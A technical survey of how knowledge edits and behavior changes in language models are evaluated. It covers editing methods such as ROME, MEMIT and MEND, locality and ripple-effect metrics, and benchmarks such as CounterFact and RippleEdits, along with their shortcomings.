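# Locality, Specificity and Ripple-Effect Tests: From Knowledge Editing to Steering and Behavioral Fine-Tuning

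## What a knowledge edit is and why its spread has to be measured

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Language models learn many facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date, for example when a prime minister leaves office or a footballer changes clubs. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact is far too expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to do it.

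A model has no separate record for each fact. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on knowledge editing, points out that each fact is spread over many weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and that each weight can affect many facts. An edit meant to change one answer can therefore change others.

In a standard example, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a small model, GPT-2-medium, to place the Louvre in Rome (*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*). They chose a false fact so that the answer "Rome" could only come from the edit, because the training text would have taught the model "Paris".

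### Facts and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model reliably predicts "Seattle". In this field, saying that a model "knows" a fact means little more than that a suitable prompt makes the right answer likely.

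Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt ("Michael Jordan plays the sport of"), and the object is the answer the model should give. An edit keeps the subject and relation and supplies a new object. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks. The difference matters for relations that allow several objects. A new employer may replace the old one, but an edit that adds a new sibling should not erase the existing siblings.

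To compare a model before and after an edit, one needs a number for the gap between two next-token distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P(w)$ for the probability that the unedited model gives to token $w$, and $P^*(w)$ for the edited model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that for "The Eiffel Tower is in" the unedited model gives Paris 0.8, Rome 0.1 and London 0.1, and that after the Louvre edit the figures are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1\ln(1)$, or about 0.12. Paris is still the top answer, so a check on the top answer alone would register nothing. Identical distributions give zero. The order of the two matters: swapping them in this example gives about 0.16. And the number measures only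 how much has changed, not whether it should have. On the prompt "The Louvre is in", a large divergence is exactly what the editor wants.

### Ways to change a fact

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts current editing methods by where they put the new fact: in weights that the editor has located, in weights that a trained helper network adjusts, in extra parameters added to the model, or in an external store that the model retrieves from. Fine-tuning is older than all of these and is the usual baseline.

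Fine-tuning trains a model further by making many small adjustments to its weights, each in the direction (the gradient) that makes the wanted output more likely. Unconstrained fine-tuning on a handful of new facts teaches the model those facts but ruins its accuracy on the others. Zhu and colleagues report almost zero accuracy on the facts they had not meant to change. Ideally, training would let errors on all other facts rise only slightly, but checking this takes a lot of computation. They instead use constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far the weights can move, $\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones and $\delta$ the maximum distance. The model does not learn the new fact if $\delta$ is too small, while too large a $\delta$ makes the method equivalent to unconstrained fine-tuning.

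Another approach is to train networks to make the edits. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a set of small networks that turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient from one example into a more targeted weight update. The gradient for a large weight matrix has too many entries to process directly, but for a single token it is the product of two vectors, so the networks process those vectors instead. Each training step uses an edit ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?"), a rephrasing ("Who is the UK PM?") and a randomly chosen unrelated question ("What team does Messi play for?"). The networks learn to make the new answer likely on the rephrasing while keeping the KL divergence from the original model small on the unrelated question. MEND therefore learns what to change and what to preserve from the examples its developers chose. *PropMEND*, a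 2025 extension, changes the training setup so that an edit also spreads to consequences of the new fact.

Locate-then-edit methods depend on an account of where a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores facts. A transformer passes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the MLP works as a memory. Its first weight matrix holds keys, each of which matches some pattern in the input. Its second holds values, which the layer adds up in proportion to how strongly each key matches. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students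 the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key; one key responded to text about television shows. Later work still uses this interpretation, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this picture into an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To find where to edit, they scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored the hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that recovery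 came from the MLPs. ROME therefore treats the second MLP matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ when the model processes the last token of "Louvre", and the value is the output vector $Wk$. The editor searches for a value $m$ that would make the model answer "Rome", then alters $W$ so that $k$ produces $m$.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the general form that many locate-then-edit methods share. The editor adds to $W$ the update $\Delta$ that minimizes

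$$\sum_{i \in \text{edits}} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{others}} \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first term measures the error on the new facts, and it is zero when the altered matrix maps each edited subject's key to exactly the new value. The second term penalizes disturbing everything else. $\Delta k_j$ is how much the update shifts the layer's output for some other key $k_j$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and raising it protects other keys but risks a weak edit. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so editing methods estimate the penalty from a sample, typically the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

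For a single edit the solution is short enough to show where side effects come from. Writing $C$ for the sum of $k_j k_j^\top$ over the sampled keys, the output for some other key $k'$ shifts by

$$\Delta k' = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{\lambda + k^\top C^{-1} k}\,(m - Wk)$$

The shift always points in the direction of the edit, and its size depends on how much $k'$ overlaps with $k$ after $C^{-1}$ discounts what keys generally have in common. A subject whose key is much like the Louvre's, perhaps another Paris museum, shifts further toward "Rome" than a subject whose key overlaps little. The penalty is a total over the whole sample, so it can be low even when a few close neighbors shift a lot.

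ROME and its successors differ mainly in how they handle the two terms. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME makes the new fact an exact requirement and, among the matrices that satisfy it, picks the one that disturbs the other keys least. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), accepts an approximate fit, which lets it write thousands of facts at once. It also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty on other keys and restricts the update to directions in which $\Delta k_j = 0$ for every sampled key. Such directions rarely exist exactly, so in practice AlphaEdit counts very small values as zero. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that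 AlphaEdit's protection of other keys was stable through 3,000 successive edits but failed after about 5,000.

None of these objectives has a term for what follows from the new fact. If the Louvre is in Rome, then presumably the Mona Lisa is too. But "Mona Lisa" has its own key, and if that key is in the protected sample, the penalty favors keeping the old answer.

In-context editing puts a statement of the new fact before the question, without changing the model's weights, and the model answers from the combined text. In the notation of *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), adding an editing prompt to "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" changes the most likely answer from Paris to the new city. The change lasts only as long as the statement stays in the prompt, so a system with many edits needs a retriever, a search component that picks the relevant edits for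 each question, as in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ren and colleagues found that a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight-editing method they tried.

### Two ways to change a behavior

Activation steering changes a model's behavior at run time, without changing its weights, by adding a fixed vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write this as $h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$, where $v$ is the direction for the behavior, $\bar{n}$ adjusts for the typical scale of the layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They compute $v$ by subtracting the average activation on prompts that suppress the behavior from the average on prompts that express it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language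 Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", to push a model's text toward affection. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of pairs to reduce noise in the vector. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually takes less data than fine-tuning and adds little overhead at run time.

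Behavioral fine-tuning changes the weights with the same kind of gradient steps that constrained fine-tuning uses for facts. Its training examples demonstrate a behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering briefly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Turner and colleagues note that naive versions of such training are known to have side effects on overall performance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares a range of steering methods with baselines that include LoRA, supervised fine-tuning and plain prompting.

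With either method, the developer may want one narrow change, just as a fact editor does, but there is no triple to define it. Given (Louvre, located in, Rome), a person can work out which other answers ought to change. A goal like "be more concise" doesn't provide that starting point. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a model more concise also made it appear less expert. Developers might disagree about whether that is damage or a natural consequence of short answers.

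### What a successful edit leaves open

Suppose the edited model now completes "The Louvre is in" with "Rome". The edit has efficacy, meaning that it succeeds on the prompt used to make the change. Efficacy is weak evidence that the edit worked as intended, because an edit can have it and still fail in either of two opposite ways.

An edit may change the model too little. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes, and probably his country of residence. Cohen and colleagues call such consequences ripple effects, and they found that editing methods often insert the new fact without updating its consequences. The model has then learned only a new answer to one question. The number of other facts that should change also varies a great deal from edit to edit. An edit that moves Rome to France should change the Colosseum's country and the language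 spoken around it, whereas one that gives a musician another sibling should change very little.

Or the model may have changed too much. In the Louvre example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that mentioning the museum led the edited model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". Testing only the edit prompt would have missed both effects.

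No single score is enough to judge an edit, because each is easy to satisfy by itself. A model that answered "Rome" to every question would have perfect efficacy and perfect generalization (success on rephrasings of the edit prompt). Locality, which many authors call specificity, is the absence of change where none should occur, so it would be perfect if the edit didn't change the model at all. An edit is good only if it applies the new fact to the inputs that the fact bears on, called its scope, and leaves the model's behavior on other inputs unchanged.

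How far do edits spread, both to the facts that should change as a result and to those that should not? Can the tests that measure this spread for facts also measure it for behavior, where people often disagree about what else should change?

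## Deciding what an edit should change and what it should leave alone

Scoring an edit requires first deciding which of the model's answers should change. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If the edit is "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the scope includes rephrasings of that question and questions whose answers follow from the new fact, such as "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM".

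The difficult inputs lie near the boundary of an edit's scope. A hard in-scope input takes some reasoning to answer from the edit, while a hard out-of-scope input resembles the edit but is unrelated to it. For example, one edit changes the type of the ship USS Lawrence to a Gearing-class destroyer. A hard in-scope question is whether the Lawrence was a Paulding-class destroyer, since the answer becomes "false". A hard out-of-scope question asks for the type of another ship, USS Sumner.

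SERAC, an editor built by Mitchell and colleagues, handles scope as a separate step. It stores edits in a memory, and a small classifier estimates whether any of them applies to a new question. If one does, a second small model answers using both the edit and the question. Otherwise, the original model answers. Mitchell and colleagues measured each step separately and found that recognizing when an edit applied was harder than working out its result. The classifier was right on 98.5% of easy in-scope questions but only 85.5% of hard ones, while the second model's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%.

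Such a classifier needs a cutoff, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another. *SAKE* (2025), which edits facts by steering activations, reports that a wider cutoff raises success on rephrasings and lowers the score on unrelated prompts.

The choice of test questions also affects how well an editor scores. On ordinary questions, MEND succeeded on 82% of in-scope inputs and wrongly changed 19% of out-of-scope answers. With the same edits but harder questions, it succeeded on 48% and wrongly changed 26%. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous". They define it by supplying in-scope and out-of-scope examples, so in practice the people who build the test set decide the scope.

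### Five groups of questions

Sorting test questions into only in scope and out of scope is too coarse for interpreting results, because each category includes questions that test different abilities. Five groups are more useful. An example is the edit that changes Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.

| Group | Question about Messi's move | Right answer after the edit | Usual names for the score |
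|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | "Lionel Messi plays for" | Inter Miami | efficacy, reliability, edit success |
| Rephrasings | "Which club is Messi with?" | Inter Miami | generalization, generality |
| Facts that follow | "Which league does Messi play in?" | Major League Soccer | portability, ripple effects |
| Related facts that do not follow | "Who is Messi's mother?" | as before | locality, specificity |
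| Distant facts | "What is the population of Poland?" | as before | locality, specificity |

The league follows from the edit only when combined with the fact that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. If a model lacks this fact, the edit can succeed perfectly and the model can still get the league wrong.

Besides the question about his mother, the fourth group includes other facts about Messi, the clubs of his former teammates in Paris, and facts about Inter Miami, such as when the club was founded. It also includes other correct answers to the edited question. Messi stayed on Argentina's national team when he joined Inter Miami, so an edit to "plays for" should remove Paris Saint-Germain and leave Argentina.

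Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, write the goal of editing as a formula. With $f$ for the original model, $f_e$ for the edited one and $y_e$ for the new answer,

$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

This works for the first two groups and the last two, but not for the third, where the right answer is "Major League Soccer" rather than "Inter Miami". Someone has to work out separate answers for facts that follow from the edit, and Yao and colleagues added a separate score for them, called portability.

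Messi's country of residence, which Cohen and colleagues think the transfer might change, doesn't fit any of the five groups. Inter Miami plays in Florida and footballers usually live near their club, but the edit doesn't rule out a home elsewhere. A test that puts residence in the third group penalizes a model for not drawing a conclusion that the edit doesn't guarantee, while one that puts it in the fourth penalizes a model for a sensible guess. The edit should make "the United States" more probable, but no test set records by how much.

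Some test sets include cases like this as if the answer were certain. To illustrate portability, Yao and colleagues change Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, then ask which city he lived in as a student. They expect the answer to change from Dublin to Ann Arbor, which is very likely but not certain, because a student can live in a nearby town.

### The same words for different groups

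Researchers use the names in the table inconsistently, and locality causes the most trouble because it can refer to either of the last two groups. Two older test sets measure it differently. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from false edits, uses facts of the same kind as the edited one, while zsRE, a set of question-and-answer edits, uses questions from an unrelated collection. When Yao and colleagues ran the editor T-Patcher on the model GPT-J with both sets, its locality was 96% on zsRE and 8% on CounterFact. The edits also differ between the two sets, so the questions may not explain the whole gap, but a locality score means little unless the reader knows which questions were used. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers generally have to fix a range of out-of-scope inputs in advance to compute the score.

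"Relation specificity" has two opposite meanings. In RippleEdits, the test set of Cohen and colleagues, it means that an edit leaves other facts about the same subject unchanged. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term the same way. In *UniEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for facts with the same relation and a different subject, such as another footballer's club, and use "subject specificity" for other facts about the same subject. In their comparison of test sets, they credit RippleEdits with relation specificity and not subject specificity, but their own definitions imply the reverse.

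When a question uses an alias for the edited subject, such as "Leo Messi" for "Lionel Messi", Chen and colleagues count the answer toward generality, while Yao and colleagues count it toward portability. An editor that handles aliases well but the consequences of an edit badly can therefore still have a respectable portability score.

No older test set covers all five groups. zsRE and CounterFact each have the edited prompt, rephrasings and one kind of locality question. RippleEdits mainly tests facts that follow from the edit, which it divides by the kind of reasoning involved, and other facts about the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues state that it has no distant facts. An edit to the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but there are too many such facts to check, and it is unclear how to sort them automatically. UniEdit, with 311,000 entries drawn from the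 public database Wikidata, has questions from every group.

Because a failed edit has perfect locality, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats locality scores as invalid when few edits succeeded. *ALOE* (2026) reports the opposite problem on Qwen3-8B, where ROME succeeded on rephrasings but had locality of 0.20 or lower. Reliability can also be much higher than portability. After a single AlphaEdit edit, Ren and colleagues measured reliability of 0.75 to 0.86 and portability of 0.10 to 0.11.

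### If Rome were in France

Most effects of the Messi edit are clear, though his residence is doubtful. The edit that moves Rome to France leaves a large share of the questions one might ask in doubt. Cohen and colleagues include the language spoken in Rome among the things that would change, but whether it would depends on why Rome now counts as part of France, which the edit doesn't specify. If France had annexed the city last year, the residents would still speak Italian. If Rome had been French for centuries, they would probably speak French. If the old records were wrong about which country governs the city, there would be no reason to revise anything about its language.

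Part of the ambiguity is whether an edit is a revision or an update. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) cites this 1991 distinction from the study of belief, in which revision means learning more about an unchanged world and update means that the world has changed. Messi's transfer is an update, so the answer to "Which club did Messi play for in 2022?" should still be Paris Saint-Germain. An edit that corrected a mistaken record could require a different answer to the same question. A triple includes no date or reason for the change, so it is unclear from the triple alone which kind of edit is meant.

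Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, trace the problem to the old facts that an editor holds fixed, which they call the deduction anchor. The edit should then change whatever follows from it and the anchor together. For example, an edit that places Rome in France doesn't contradict, on its own, the old fact that people in Rome speak Italian or the old fact that people in French cities speak French. But once Rome is in France, those two facts can't both be true, so someone has to choose which one to drop.

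Liu and colleagues reject two ways to avoid choosing. The first is to hold no old facts fixed, a position they attribute to Mitchell and colleagues, although Mitchell and colleagues' definition of scope includes consequences. Almost nothing would then follow from an edit except its own rephrasings. We couldn't even infer that Messi plays in Major League Soccer, because that depends on the old fact that Inter Miami plays there. The second is to keep every old fact that does not directly conflict with the edit, which they say Cohen and colleagues implicitly do. In the Rome example, this keeps both facts about language and produces a contradiction.

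### The argument that the right result is often undetermined

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve open problems with editing. Several of them combine into one argument against the usual way of testing:

1. The aim of editing is for a model to take in a new fact and keep its other answers consistent with it. That is belief revision, a problem on which philosophers have no single accepted theory.
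2. What a new fact implies depends on what one already believes. Suppose every raven seen so far is black, and one object in the world remains unseen. If it turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and both be rational.
3. A language model has background beliefs of its own, which may differ from those of the people who write the test. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had taken them into account.
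4. Many edits leave several worlds open even to people who share a background. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, would both be American, both Canadian, or both something else? If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, where would the new address be?
5. Edits arrive without the context that would help, such as a source or a conversation. "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no explanation.

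So for many questions, the edit alone does not determine a right answer, and a test set that marks one answer as correct relies on an assumption that is not part of the edit.

Hase and colleagues themselves question the first premise. A model trained on the writing of many people may imitate their various beliefs without having settled beliefs. In that case, a contradictory answer might not result from the edit. But this doesn't justify the tests, which also rest on the assumption that answers should be consistent.

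The third premise is too strong for simple consequences. Yao and colleagues drop a portability question if the model can't supply the linking fact. In the Messi example, that fact is the league Inter Miami plays in. Cohen and colleagues likewise use only questions that the model could answer correctly before the edit. These filters check the one background fact that the expected reasoning needs. They don't check for other information in the model that could make a different conclusion reasonable, and that information is what matters in the example of Rome's language.

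The argument therefore mostly doesn't affect the edited prompt and its rephrasings, but it applies fully to the boundary between facts that follow from the edit and related facts that don't. There are three main replies.

#### Test only what strictly follows

A test can check only the consequences that hold in every world consistent with the edit. *DeltaLogic* (2026) does this for reasoning problems by changing one premise at a time, in ways whose logical effect on the answer is known. Small models failed by keeping the old answer when it should have changed, by wrongly expressing uncertainty, or by changing answers that should have stayed the same. Facts about the world are harder to test this strictly. Messi's league follows from his club only if Inter Miami's league is held fixed, so the test designer must still choose what to hold fixed, though few people would dispute that choice. A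 test this strict can't cover residence, language, or any other consequence that is merely probable, and much of what people infer from news is only probable.

#### Use changes that really happened

Half of the 4,000 edits that Cohen and colleagues say they collected are of this type. They come from facts that changed in Wikidata during a 250-day period after July 2022. Hase and colleagues also suggest using facts that postdate a model's training. With real changes like these, a tester can look up the correct answer to a related question, such as where Messi lives. But the model gets only the triple and can't infer his address from the name of his club, so a wrong answer may only show that it wasn't given enough information. Hase and colleagues add that recent events may not resemble old facts that a model has misunderstood, and correcting those is another important use of editing.

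Liu and colleagues supply the missing information by replacing the bare fact with a description of an event that would make it true. They had GPT-3.5 write such descriptions for CounterFact edits, along with questions, some of which have "I don't know" as the correct answer. Models were more certain of their answers when given the event than when given the fact alone. This result measures confidence, not correctness, but the approach does fit the Rome case, because "France annexed Rome last year" makes it clear that the residents still speak Italian.

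#### Score probabilities against a stated standard

The remaining reply is to accept that many consequences are uncertain and work out how uncertain a rational reasoner would be. Hase and colleagues tried this in an artificial world where the correct degree of uncertainty is known exactly. They generated a text of 204 million tokens stating 100,000 facts, with names and relations from Wikidata. They made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied, for instance, makes some occupations more likely but guarantees none. They then trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on the text from scratch.

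The standard was a Bayesian model fitted to the same text. It treats each sentence as one observation, and an edit as many more: either 1,000, or as many as it takes to make the new fact at least 95% probable. For a fact that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities. The probability that person $s$ has occupation $o$ is

$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_{u} p(o \mid u)\; p(u \mid s)$$

where $u$ runs over the places where $s$ might have studied. An edit to a person's education changes $p(u \mid s)$, and the formula gives the exact effect on occupation.

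They made 5,000 test cases and edited the transformer with a minimal form of LoRA. The table shows how often the transformer's top answer agreed with the Bayesian model's, before and after editing. The right-hand column covers only edits that should also change a second fact about the same subject.

| Question about | All edits | Edits that should change a second fact |
|---|---|---|
| the edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
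| same subject, dependent relation | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| other subject, edited relation | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| other subject, other relation | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.98 → 0.98 |

Efficacy was perfect and other subjects were almost undisturbed, but when a second fact should have changed, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. The edits would therefore look excellent on a test that measured only efficacy and the effect on other subjects. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. For such dependent facts, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

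The editing method may not be the only cause of the failure. The transformer gave inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences even before any edit, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better. They also tried only one editing method. The standard itself involves choices, such as which relations depend on which, though here they are written down, so others can dispute them.

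To apply the method to Messi, we would need the probability that a player lives in his club's country. We could estimate it by counting other players, much as the Bayesian model counts graduates, but the estimate would depend on whether we counted all professionals, only famous ones, or only those who moved abroad late in their careers.

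## Testing rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects

Few would dispute that after an edit changes Messi's club, a rephrased question about his club should get the new answer and another player's club should stay the same. Whether his address should also change is more debatable. Two older test sets, zsRE and CounterFact, cover only the clearer cases. Researchers still rely on them, and *ALOE*, from September 2026, uses both in its experiments.

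### Where the prompts come from

zsRE started in 2017 as a question-answering task, and researchers adapted it for editing in 2021. Meng and colleagues used a version with 10,000 records, each consisting of a fact to write into the model, one rephrasing and one unrelated fact. The unrelated fact is a random draw from the rest of the set, so an edit to someone's workplace might come with a question about the cast of a film. Each score is the percentage of questions on which the edited model's most likely answer matches the stored one.

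Randomly drawn questions turned out to be a weak test. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly. After editing with each of seven methods, it answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly, even though some of those methods do obvious damage elsewhere. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is insensitive because an edit is most likely to disturb subjects close to the edited one, and a random question is rarely about one of those. Specificity also barely changed when Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to the newer Llama 3 8B. It went from 31.9% to 32.6%, while accuracy on the edited zsRE facts rose from 37% to 94%.

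Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test closer to the edit. They made each of its 21,919 records in four steps:

1. Take a true fact from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written templates for each relation.
2. Replace the object with a false one that fits the same relation.
3. Use one template for the edit prompt and others for two rephrasings.
4. Search Wikidata for other subjects that share the relation and the original object, and sample ten prompts about them. These are the neighborhood prompts.

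False facts make the edits harder. Earlier test sets often used new answers that the model already considered likely, so an editor had little to change. Meng and colleagues chose neighbors that share the original answer because they expected a model to represent such subjects similarly. Under the formula for $\Delta k'$ given earlier, that similarity would expose the neighbors more to the edit.

One record concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edit changes her mother tongue from French to English.

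| Type of prompt | Example | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | English |
| Rephrasing | "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native" | English |
| Neighborhood | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | French |
| Neighborhood | "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" | French |

The rephrasing opens with an irrelevant sentence, so it also tests whether the edit still works when the preceding text changes. Three of the record's ten neighborhood prompts are about the politician François Bayrou, so the prompts cover only eight people and are not ten independent checks.

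### The scores

CounterFact's scores compare the probabilities of just two answers. Write $P^*$ for the edited model's probabilities, $o_{\text{new}}$ for the new answer (English) and $o_{\text{old}}$ for the original one (French). The efficacy score (ES), paraphrase score (PS), neighborhood score (NS) and neighborhood magnitude (NM) are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ES} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{edit prompts}} \mathbf{1}\left[P^*(o_{\text{new}} \mid x) > P^*(o_{\text{old}} \mid x)\right] \\
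\mathrm{PS} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{rephrasings}} \mathbf{1}\left[P^*(o_{\text{new}} \mid x) > P^*(o_{\text{old}} \mid x)\right] \\
\mathrm{NS} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{neighborhood}} \mathbf{1}\left[P^*(o_{\text{old}} \mid x) > P^*(o_{\text{new}} \mid x)\right] \\
\mathrm{NM} &= \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{neighborhood}} \left(P^*(o_{\text{old}} \mid x) - P^*(o_{\text{new}} \mid x)\right)
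\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. Meng and colleagues also combine ES, PS and NS into a single score, their harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the three is low.

Suppose that for Montesquieu the unedited model gives French a probability of 0.60 and English 0.02, and that the Darrieux edit changes these to 0.30 and 0.25. The neighborhood score still counts the prompt as a full success because French is ahead of English. The neighborhood magnitude reflects the damage, falling from 0.58 to 0.05. But the prompt would count as a success even if German had risen to 0.40 and the model now answered "German". Such changes are common. In their 2026 study of locality scores, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT. The neighborhood score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's top next token stayed the same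 on just 76.8% of the prompts.

These scores are still the default. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls them the standard protocol and uses the same comparisons.

### ROME's results in 2022

Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact together with ROME. Their results on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, cover 2,000 records:

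| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model give the new answer to rephrased prompts, but also to most prompts about similar subjects. Constrained fine-tuning mostly preserved the answers about similar subjects but failed on about half the rephrasings. Only ROME did well on both. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 100.0 on the edited prompts, 96.4 on rephrasings and 75.4 on similar subjects, where the unedited model scored 78.1.

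Text generated by the edited models is consistent with these numbers. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, a model edited with MEND also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. The model edited with ROME kept Millikan in astronomy, where the unedited model had placed him. ROME lost only three or four points on prompts about similar subjects, so it appeared to have almost no side effects.

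### Putting the edit in front of the question

None of the neighborhood prompts mentions the edited subject. That is a serious gap, because in the Louvre example of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, Obama's birthplace became Rome when the text mentioned the museum. They therefore built CounterFact+, which puts a statement of the edit before each neighborhood prompt. In the Montesquieu item, the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" now comes before "The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French, since Darrieux's language has no bearing on Montesquieu's. (CounterFactPlus, which *STEAM* (2025) describes, is a different test set: 1,031 CounterFact records with added questions that take several steps of reasoning.)

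Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time and compared neighborhood scores on the two sets of prompts. In this table of GPT-J results, the last column is each method's drop minus the unedited model's drop.

| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
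| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the unedited model's drop comes from recency bias, a tendency of language models to repeat what they have just processed. The added sentence does end in "English". Only the amount by which an edited model's drop exceeds the unedited model's can be attributed to the edit. This excess is small for constrained fine-tuning and large for ROME and MEMIT.

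The ranking of the methods also changes. On CounterFact, MEMIT was best and constrained fine-tuning tied with ROME for last, but on CounterFact+ constrained fine-tuning came first. On the smaller GPT-2-medium, ROME scored 0.72 and constrained fine-tuning 0.52 on the original prompts, but on the new ones ROME scored 0.11 and constrained fine-tuning 0.21.

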